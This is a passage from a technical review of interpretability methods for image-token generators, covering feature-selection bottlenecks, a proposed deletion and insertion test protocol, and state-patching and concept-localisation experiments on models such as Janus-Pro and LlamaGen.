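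REAL-X, a selector from the same paper, trains against such an evaluator from the start. The table compares REAL-X with L2X and INVASE on the digits. INVASE resembles L2X but penalizes each selected feature instead of fixing how many are selected.

| Selector | Accuracy with its own second network | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

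L2X's 11.4% is about what we'd get by always answering "1", the most common digit. On detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections, shown in no fixed order, on 50 of these X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57.

The coin flips need adjusting for small token sets. With 256 positions, they keep about 128 tokens, nearly always between 100 and 156. The evaluator would almost never be trained on a grid with only 20 tokens, so a poor score might just reflect an unfamiliar input. The same concern applies to L2X's single pixel, although it doesn't make the 96.0% figure credible. A better procedure would draw the number of tokens at random first and then the positions, much as Arora and colleagues draw a new set size at each training step.

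Jointly trained selectors can also leave out a number that affects the answer. In Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, one number acts as a switch that determines which group of other numbers affects the answer. A selector can use the switch to choose the right group and then drop the switch, because the choice of group already reveals its value. L2X kept the switch in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always kept it. REAL-X included more irrelevant numbers than INVASE but fewer than L2X.

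Retraining doesn't catch this kind of leak because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, a new network trained on the masked images can learn the code too.

CORTEX doesn't train a selector together with its extractor, so training doesn't reward it for signalling the concept through its choice of positions. But those positions can still reveal information in a deletion test. For example, covering every token on a goldfinch with grey leaves a hole in the shape of the bird. Replacing the tokens with donor codes instead makes the outline much harder to see.

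### Whether a code keeps its meaning

A list of codes for goldfinches in general depends on what its codes mean across many pictures, because it adds up counts from all of them, whereas a set from one picture depends only on what its codes mean in that picture.

As noted with the bias study, an object's tokens can change completely when the image is transformed, which is one reason for caution. *Understand Before You Generate* illustrates this with two slightly different views of one image, encoded for LlamaGen, a next-token generator with a VQGAN-style codebook. The paper attributes the change to the codebook's training, which rewards compression and accurate reconstruction but not using the same code for the same thing. It doesn't measure how often this happens, so we don't know how common the problem is or whether it affects VQGAN's goldfinches.

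We could check this directly by shifting a generated picture a few pixels, encoding it again and counting how many positions on the bird keep their codes, after allowing for the shift. If few do, it would make sense to count codes as the same when swapping them doesn't visibly change the decoded patch.

The opposite problem arises when a code has different effects in different pictures. Suppose that replacing a code lowers the goldfinch probability by 0.10 in half of the pictures and raises it by 0.10 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. A method that ignores the sign, as CORTEX does, would record an effect of 0.10 each time and could rank the code near the top. Swapping the code for the same alternative in many pictures would show that the effect changes sign.

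The paper's remedy is to train the predictor to produce similar internal features for two views of an image, without changing the codebook. With this and the paper's other changes to training, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the image's class from those features rose from 21.00% to 55.23%. So a generator may represent "wing" more consistently in its predictor's features than in its codes, and those features could be a better unit to count in an explanation that covers many pictures.

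### Stability

A bottleneck may return the wing token with one random seed and the head token with another, as in the four-token example. This doesn't prove that the search failed, so we should test each set separately. If both are sufficient, the picture contains redundant evidence, and their union is the natural candidate for a necessary set. If only one is sufficient, the search is unreliable.

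The overlap between runs also needs a baseline. Two random sets of 20 tokens from a grid of 256 share about 1.6 tokens on average. The expected overlap is higher if both methods simply select tokens in the region of the bird.

Similar test scores don't guarantee similar sets. When Schulz and colleagues varied $\beta$ over a hundredfold range on ResNet-50, the share of top-scoring pixels inside the object's bounding box stayed between 0.574 and 0.620. This suggests that the heatmaps find the object about equally well across that range, but they may still highlight different parts of it.

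Agreement between methods can also depend on what they rank. When Arora and colleagues compared rankings of language model components, MAttr's rankings clearly differed from those of the weaker gradient methods for MLP blocks, which process each position separately, but not for attention heads. The stronger methods gave rankings similar to MAttr's. For image tokens, a second extractor should probably have a different architecture and different training pictures, because two extractors trained on the same pictures might both rely on thistles.

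A faithful selection must also change when we replace the explained network's weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation did badly on this test, as we described in the earlier comparison of heatmaps. For an image generator, the result depends on which network we randomize.

If we randomized VQGAN's decoder but kept the token grid and the extractor unchanged, the picture would turn into meaningless patterns. CORTEX would still select the same 20 tokens, because its score never uses the decoder. CORTEX can therefore explain how the extractor recognizes a goldfinch from tokens. We would need a separate test that runs the decoder before claiming that the decoder uses those tokens to draw a goldfinch.

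### A proposed test protocol

The protocol below is a proposal, not an established benchmark. It tests selected sets of 20 tokens on 500 new VQGAN pictures that outside classifiers recognize as goldfinches. The signal is the share of edited pictures that those classifiers still label "goldfinch". Donor grids come from ten pictures of other classes. Each selected set has five control sets. Each control set contains 20 other tokens from the same picture, arranged about as compactly and taken from the bird where possible.

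| Step | What to do | Result that counts against the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep | Copy the 20 tokens into the same positions of a donor grid and decode it | Classifiers see a goldfinch no more often than with the control tokens |
| 2. Delete | Replace the 20 tokens in the goldfinch grid with the donor's codes and decode it | Classifiers see a goldfinch as often as after deleting the control tokens |
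| 3. Change the filler | Repeat steps 1 and 2 with codes drawn at their usual frequencies | The set beats the controls with only one of the fillers |
| 4. Check for leaks | Predict the class from the positions alone, then from the tokens with an evaluator trained on random masks of every size | The tokens predict the class no better than the positions do |
| 5. Check the codes, if the explanation pools them | Replace each listed code with the same alternative in many pictures | The effect on the goldfinch signal often changes direction |
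| 6. Repeat the search | Use five random seeds, half and double the value of $\beta$ where there is one, and a second extractor | The sets overlap little more than chance, and the alternatives fail step 1 |
| 7. Randomize the weights | Randomize the network that the explanation is about and select again | Most of the same tokens come back |

The thresholds should be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Steps 1 and 2 require 120 decoded pictures for each original, or 60,000 in total, and step 3 doubles that. Even the doubled total is far below the million pictures that CORTEX's extractors trained on. The predictor doesn't have to run again, which also means the protocol can't show how the tokens affect it.

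A set that fails step 2 can still be useful. Suppose classifiers detect a goldfinch in 70% of the donor grids that contain the selected tokens and in 15% of those that contain the controls. Suppose also that they still detect one in 60% of the pictures after the selected tokens are deleted, compared with 65% after the controls are deleted. The 20 selected tokens are then usually sufficient but rarely necessary. The next experiment would be to remove them and search the remaining 236 tokens for a second sufficient set.

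## Does the generator itself use the tokens that carry the concept?

The proposed protocol can't show whether the predictor uses the selected tokens to choose others, because a finished grid doesn't record how the predictor arrived at each code.

### Two predictors that make the same pictures

In the four-token example, $t_1$ on the wing and $t_2$ on the head each match the concept perfectly, so each carries one bit about it. Suppose the predictor generates $t_1$ first. It might generate $t_1$ from the label and then copy $t_1$ into $t_2$ without using the label again. Another predictor might generate both tokens from the label, without using $t_1$ to generate $t_2$.

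| | Copying predictor | Label-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Information in $t_1$ about the concept | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information in $t_2$ about the concept | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Effect on $t_2$ of changing $t_1$ | $t_2$ changes too | None |
| Effect on $t_1$ of changing $t_2$ | None | None |

The two predictors produce the same grids equally often, so no method that works only from finished grids can tell them apart, however good its extractor or bottleneck. We have to change $t_1$ while the predictor is running and see whether $t_2$ changes with it. Editing a finished grid and decoding it again, as in CORTEX's test on pictures of birds, can't show this because the predictor has already run.

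The predictor can also use a token that carries no information about the concept. Suppose an early token determines whether the bird faces left or right, and every species faces each way equally often. The token then carries zero bits about the species, but the predictor needs it to place the head.

### Reading a colour and changing it

Huang, an independent researcher, changed the internal states of the image generator Janus-Pro-7B while it was running and described the results in a preprint. The model can also interpret images. It turns a text prompt into 576 tokens, in raster order on a 24 by 24 grid.

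The first experiment compared reading an object's colour with changing it. A transformer computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, at every position to make its prediction. Huang trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to name the object's colour from the hidden states at the image tokens. The probe picked the right colour out of ten 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

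Huang then tried to change the colour of an object, for instance to turn a blue car red, by adding the probe's direction for the new colour to the states at the start of the sequence. This overrode the colour in the prompt in 26.7% of trials, no better than a random direction. So although the probe could read the colour from the states, adding its direction to the early ones wasn't an effective way to change the colour.

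The model may still use this direction, since adding it at every position overrode the prompt in nearly all trials. But Huang reports the random-direction control only for the early states. Without the same control for the whole sequence, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the colour direction and how much from the size of the change.

### Copying states from one run into another

The main experiments change the generator's hidden states instead of relying on a probe. Huang generated an image from the prompt "a red car", saved the hidden states at one layer, and used them to replace the states at a chosen stretch of positions in a run with the prompt "a blue car". If the second car came out red, the pair counted as a flip. Huang used CLIP to check colour, size and material, and an object detector to check count and position. For the attributes checked with CLIP, the new picture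 also had to resemble the original, because a plain red rectangle would otherwise pass as a red car.

Copying the states at all 576 positions flipped the colour at each of the six layers tested. Copying only the first 11 or 64 positions almost never did, at any layer. Huang then copied increasingly long stretches from the first position onward and recorded the length at which the flip rate first reached 50%. The table also includes a second generator, LlamaGen-XL, which uses 256 tokens. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

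| Attribute | Janus-Pro-7B, tokens copied out of 576 | Prompt pairs | LlamaGen-XL, tokens copied out of 256 | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 48 (24–352) | 8 | 80 (24–128) | 20 |
| Position | 84 (72–168) | 3 | 16 (16–32) | 34 |
| Size | 163 (128–327) | 12 | 48 (16–128) | 52 |
| Colour | 186 (156–220) | 11 | 64 (48–96) | 40 |
| Object presence | 216 (130–456) | 11 | 192 (160–192) | 64 |
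| Material | 232 (184–402) | 9 | 128 (80–128) | 42 |

Huang concludes that the generator determines layout early and appearance later. A third model, Lumina-mGPT 2.0, showed the same order for the two attributes tested. Position reached 50% after a third of the model's 9,216 tokens, and colour reached 50% after half of them, with 18 pairs for each attribute.

The samples are small, especially on Janus-Pro, where the result for position is based on three pairs. In a separate check with four pairs for count, the halfway point came at 120 tokens instead of 48, just before size at 134. On LlamaGen-XL, count came after colour. The figures for LlamaGen-XL leave out the rule that the new picture must resemble the original. With that rule, position moves to 32 tokens and colour to 80, and their intervals overlap.

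Starting every stretch at the first token favours early positions, so Huang also compared two stretches of equal length on Janus-Pro. Copying the first 144 tokens flipped appearance in 29% of pairs and layout in 62%. Copying the next 144 flipped appearance in 58% and layout in 52%. The second stretch clearly changes appearance more often, but it still changes layout about half the time, so the first 144 tokens can't completely fix the layout. The interval for the difference between the two kinds of attribute runs from 1 to 78 percentage points.

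Object presence is probably the most relevant attribute in the table for goldfinches, since the concept is a kind of object. Huang groups presence with layout, but presence came later than colour on both generators. It came last on LlamaGen-XL, where the test was whether copying adds a second object that isn't in the prompt. Huang doesn't use the LlamaGen-XL result as evidence for either group. None of these experiments tests when a generator determines a bird's species.

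The control experiments suggest that the copied states carry specific attributes. When the two prompts differed in colour, copying the whole sequence flipped the colour in 23 of 24 pairs. Copying states from a pair that differed in size flipped the colour in 5 of 24, and copying the right states only at the start flipped it in 2 of 24. The result for size is weaker, because states from the wrong kind of pair flipped the size in 10 of 22. Huang attributes this to CLIP being unreliable at telling large from small.

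### What happens to the colour when the object moves

The halfway point for colour may simply be the point at which the generator draws the object. To test this, Huang placed objects at the top, centre or bottom of the picture and copied four rows of states at a time. Copying rows 5 to 8 flipped the colour in 37% of pairs, compared with 32% for rows 9 to 12, 16% for rows 13 to 16, and none for the last eight rows. The rows that mattered most were also lower when the object was at the centre than when it was at the top.

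Huang argues that if the critic's explanation were right, the effect would be largest in the bottom rows, because the generator draws those last. This argument seems wrong, because if copying only repainted the object where it stood, the effect should follow the object, as it mostly did. The experiment shows that position in the picture matters as well as time, but it doesn't distinguish repainting an object from influencing later tokens.

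Leaving out any one four-row band and copying the rest lowered the flip rate by at most 13 points. So some bands are often enough to change the colour, but no single band is usually necessary.

### States and codes

Huang copied hidden states rather than codes, and in most of the Janus-Pro experiments did so at the first layer. The altered states can affect later positions directly through attention, without going through the codes. A flip in these experiments therefore doesn't prove that swapping the codes alone would have the same effect.

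The experiment on LlamaGen-XL comes much closer. Huang copied the last hidden state, from which the model computes the probabilities for the code at that position. No later position receives this state, so it can affect the rest of the picture only through the codes the model picks. Copying it at all 256 positions reproduced the other run's picture exactly. Since later positions can't affect earlier ones, copying it at the first 64 positions should give the same first 64 codes as the other run. The procedure therefore amounts to swapping codes while the model is still generating the picture.

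Swapping the 64 codes for the top quarter of the picture gave half of the pairs the other run's colour. In these pictures, the predictor seems to have continued the swapped colour despite still having the original prompt. Part of the object may lie in the swapped quarter, which would inflate the result. Counting only the colours of objects in the lower three quarters would settle this.

The result for position is harder to interpret. Swapping the top row of 16 codes changed which side the object was on in half of the pairs. A single row can't hold the whole arrangement, so the predictor must have used it in choosing what went below. But with only two sides, we'd also expect 50% if any change to the top row made the generator place the objects afresh. LlamaGen-XL rarely follows instructions about position, and only 34 of 450 pairs showed the right arrangement in both pictures before the swap.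 Swapping in a row from an unrelated picture would show whether the codes pass on a particular layout or only disturb the old one.

### Repairing pictures with 16 tokens

Huang used these results to build a repair method, LOCUS. When a picture doesn't match its prompt, GPT-4.1 identifies what is wrong, such as the count or the colour. LOCUS then adjusts the states at 16 positions in the part of the sequence where changes seem to affect that attribute. Janus-Pro generates the picture again with the same random seed, and the adjusted states determine the codes at those positions.

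Huang compared this with adjusting 16 positions elsewhere, on 280 demanding prompts from the GenEval++ benchmark:

| Where the 16 positions are | Pictures that match the prompt |
|---|---|
| No repair | 24.6% |
| Late in the sequence | 23.2% |
| Middle of the sequence | 29.3% |
| Random stretch | 40.7% |
| Start of the sequence | 43.6% |
| Chosen by LOCUS | 46.8% |

Sixteen tokens cover less than 3% of the picture, too little to turn two apples into three directly, so most of the improvement must come from the tokens the predictor chose after them. This is good evidence that a predictor uses its earlier tokens, and in this case the codes themselves were changed.

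The evidence that each attribute has its own place is weaker. LOCUS repaired 55 prompts that adjustments at the start didn't, while the reverse was true for 46. Early changes also give the generator more room to produce a different picture, and GPT-4.1 rates the attempts as well as the final result, so some of the benefit may come from trying several pictures and keeping a good one. A second judge, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking probably isn't just a quirk of GPT-4.1.

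### Disturbing tokens with noise

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Critical-Token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation*, added noise to image tokens during generation. Noise in the first 58 tokens changed the overall structure of the picture, while noise in tokens 250 to 308 changed only local details.

This fits Huang's results on layout, but the evidence is a single figure with no measurements. The figure's description omits which generator was used and whether the disturbed and undisturbed runs used the same random numbers. If they didn't, a run disturbed at the start would have more freshly drawn tokens than one disturbed later, so it would differ more from the undisturbed run even if the first 58 tokens had no special role.

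Zhang and colleagues also tested which tokens are worth training on. They trained Janus-Pro-1B by reinforcement learning, updating it only for selected tokens, and scored it on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. The model scored 0.82 when trained on the first tokens, 0.82 when trained on the tokens that varied most between pictures for the same prompt, and 0.81 when trained on tokens at the edges of regions. In this test, early tokens were about as useful for training as the other two groups, even though they may influence more of the picture.

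### Where the prompt enters

The label-only predictor in the first table doesn't need its earlier tokens because it can go back to the label each time. Jiang and colleagues looked for the places where next-scale generators take a concept from the prompt. Their method, LoCo, ranks every combination of layer, scale and position by how much the words for the concept contribute through attention:

$$\mathrm{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \left[\sum_{j \in I} a^{h}_{p,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\right]_{h=1}^{H} \right\rVert_2$$

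Here $I$ is the set of words for the concept, such as "The Batman", and $a^h_{p,j}$ is the attention weight from position $p$ to word $j$ in attention head $h$, at layer $\ell$ and scale $s$. $v^h_j$ is the vector that head passes on from word $j$. LoCo joins the sums from all $H$ heads into one vector, takes its norm and averages the result over many prompts.

A high score shows that a lot of the word's signal reaches a place, but later layers may not use it. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the ranking by replacing the prompt with a neutral version at the top 5% of places. For example, "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" became "a person walking in a snowy forest". The other places still received the original prompt.

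On Infinity-8B, this cut nudity detections from 211 to 55 over 4,703 prompts chosen to provoke unsafe pictures. In a separate test, it cut violence detections from 1,282 to 251. It also made pictures from ordinary captions much worse, as measured by FID, which is lower when generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones. FID rose from 29.32 to 52.42 with nudity suppressed and to 46.24 with violence suppressed. HunyuanImage-3.0 showed a similar pattern, with nudity detections falling from 652 to 80 and FID rising from 26.35 to 48.32.

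Only the version of LoCo that fine-tunes the model at the selected places leaves image quality nearly identical to that of the original models, although Jiang and colleagues say this of LoCo in general. On Infinity-8B, this version had 75 nudity detections and an FID of 29.90. It is the more practical filter, but it changes the model's weights, so its results are weaker evidence of how the original model works.

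They also compared the top 5% of places with other choices on 500 prompts. The scores are CLIP's ratings of how well the pictures match the target concept and the rest of the prompt:

| Places changed in Infinity | Match with the target concept | Match with the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

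The ranking clearly finds places that matter. Changing the lowest-ranked places did almost nothing, and changing random ones damaged the rest of the picture more than the concept. But it isn't clear which version of LoCo produced these numbers. Jiang and colleagues describe the test as an intervention, then give the same fall from 0.284 to 0.185 while discussing fine-tuning. The match with the rest of the prompt didn't change, which looks more like the fine-tuned version, given how much the prompt swap raised the FID.

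The selected places are stable. Sets from two random seeds overlapped by 89.6% on average, measured as the share of places in either set that appear in both. The overlap was 83.7% for different prompts about the same concept. For different concepts it was 4.4%, close to the roughly 2.6% expected from two random sets of this size, so different concepts use almost entirely separate places.

LoCo shows where the prompt affects the predictor, but not which image tokens the predictor uses afterwards. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signal LoCo intercepts comes in the first two of ten scales, so the coarse tokens may well pass the concept on to the finer ones. To test this, we could keep the original prompt for the first two scales and use the neutral one for the other eight. If Batman still appeared, the later scales must have got him from the coarse tokens.

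### Tokens that the decoder ignores

A predictor could rely on a token that the decoder ignores. Changing the token would then affect the picture only through the later tokens. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem token neglect and proposes a training method, CompTok, to prevent it. CompTok's tokens are continuous vectors in a one-dimensional sequence, with no codebook, so the paper's results don't carry over directly to VQGAN.

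CompTok's decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and could fill in plausible details without using every token. To discourage this, a second network $Q$ has to recover all $K$ tokens from the decoded picture $\hat{x}$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{MI} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(z_k \mid \hat{x})\right]$$

This works like the extractor's bound on information, except that the target is each token $z_k$ instead of the concept. If the decoder ignores a token that is independent of the others, the picture contains no information about it, so $Q$ can't recover it.

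However, it may not work for redundant tokens. If $t_2$ is always a copy of $t_1$, the decoder can ignore $t_2$ and $Q$ can still recover it from the visible effects of $t_1$. Another part of CompTok's training should help. It mixes tokens from two pictures, decodes the mixture and has $Q$ recover the mixed tokens. When $t_1$ and $t_2$ come from different pictures, $Q$ can't infer $t_2$ from $t_1$.

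To measure how sensitive a decoder is, Zhao and colleagues start with random tokens and adjust them by gradient descent until the decoded image gets closer to a target picture. Their score, AvgIG, is the average gain per step:

$$\Delta I_t = \frac{N}{2}\log_2\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_t}{\mathrm{MSE}_{t+1}}$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the pixels and $N$ is their number. CompTok scored 0.43. Removing the first recovery loss lowered the score to 0.21, and removing the version for mixed tokens lowered it to 0.29. Images from a generator trained on the tokens also got worse, with FID rising from 1.60 to 2.45 and 2.68. So both losses seem to make the decoder more sensitive to its tokens, as the example of copied tokens suggests.

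Some tokenizers with a codebook scored much lower, including VQGAN at 0.19 and LlamaGen at 0.17. These scores aren't enough to conclude that their decoders ignore tokens, because the score is based on small continuous changes and a VQGAN token can't change that way. The score also covers the whole sequence, so it doesn't show whether a decoder ignores a particular token.

If Zhao and colleagues applied the formula exactly as published to pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, a score of 0.43 means that each step reduced the error by about 0.0009%, and all 100 steps together by less than 0.1%. The score would then measure only the slope near random tokens, which are far from the tokens that make real pictures. A better test for VQGAN would be to swap one code at a time in real grids and measure the change in the picture.

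### A bottleneck on what the predictor receives

A bottleneck can measure use by the predictor, but the mask has to hide earlier tokens from the predictor while it makes its choices. The target has to change too:

| Question | Where the mask goes | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens carry information about the concept? | Between the finished grid and the extractor | The concept label |
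| Which tokens does the decoder use to show it? | Between the finished grid and the decoder | A classifier's label for the decoded picture |
| Which tokens does the predictor use? | Between the earlier tokens and the predictor | The probabilities of the later tokens |

None of the studies described in this section does this. The version below is derived here, using the earlier penalty for discrete tokens. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the grid as the predictor receives it, with the token at position $j$ visible with probability $\lambda_j$ and otherwise hidden. The label $c$ always stays visible. We then minimize

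$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\, D\big(p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, c)\,\|\,p(s_i \mid \tilde{s}_{<i}, c)\big) + \beta \sum_j \lambda_j H(s_j)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. The first term is the number of bits by which the predictor's choices become less accurate when it can't see some of the earlier tokens. The second charges for the tokens that it can see.

This objective can give different results for the two predictors that make the same pictures. Suppose the copying predictor makes $t_2$ match $t_1$ only 90% of the time, and predicts $t_2$ at even odds when $t_1$ is hidden. Hiding $t_1$ adds 0.531 bits to the first term and showing it adds $\beta$ to the second, so minimizing the objective keeps $t_1$ if $\beta$ is below 0.531. It also drops $t_2$, provided that no later token depends on it. For the label-only predictor, hiding either token doesn't change the first term, so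 minimizing the objective drops both at any positive $\beta$.

A transformer can compute its predictions for every position of a finished grid in one pass, so this version needs no new random draws. But it measures only direct use. If the predictor copies $t_1$ into $t_2$ and then $t_2$ into a third token, hiding $t_1$ doesn't affect the third token as long as $t_2$ is visible. To measure the full influence of $t_1$, we have to change it and regenerate every token after it.

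The objective also keeps tokens that help the predictor draw the perch or the sky. To focus on goldfinches, the target has to be the concept in the tokens the predictor generates afterwards. The label can't stay "goldfinch", as when the predictor fills in blanks, so we could change it to "tench", force the selected goldfinch tokens into place during generation, and use an extractor to check whether the remaining tokens show a goldfinch. The extractor mustn't see the forced tokens, or a beak we put there ourselves would count as a success.

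This concept version takes much more compute, since every trial requires generating a new picture. The reinforcement-learning version of MAttr would suit it. For either objective, a masked generator such as MaskGIT would probably be easiest to start with, because we could hide tokens with its own mask symbol.
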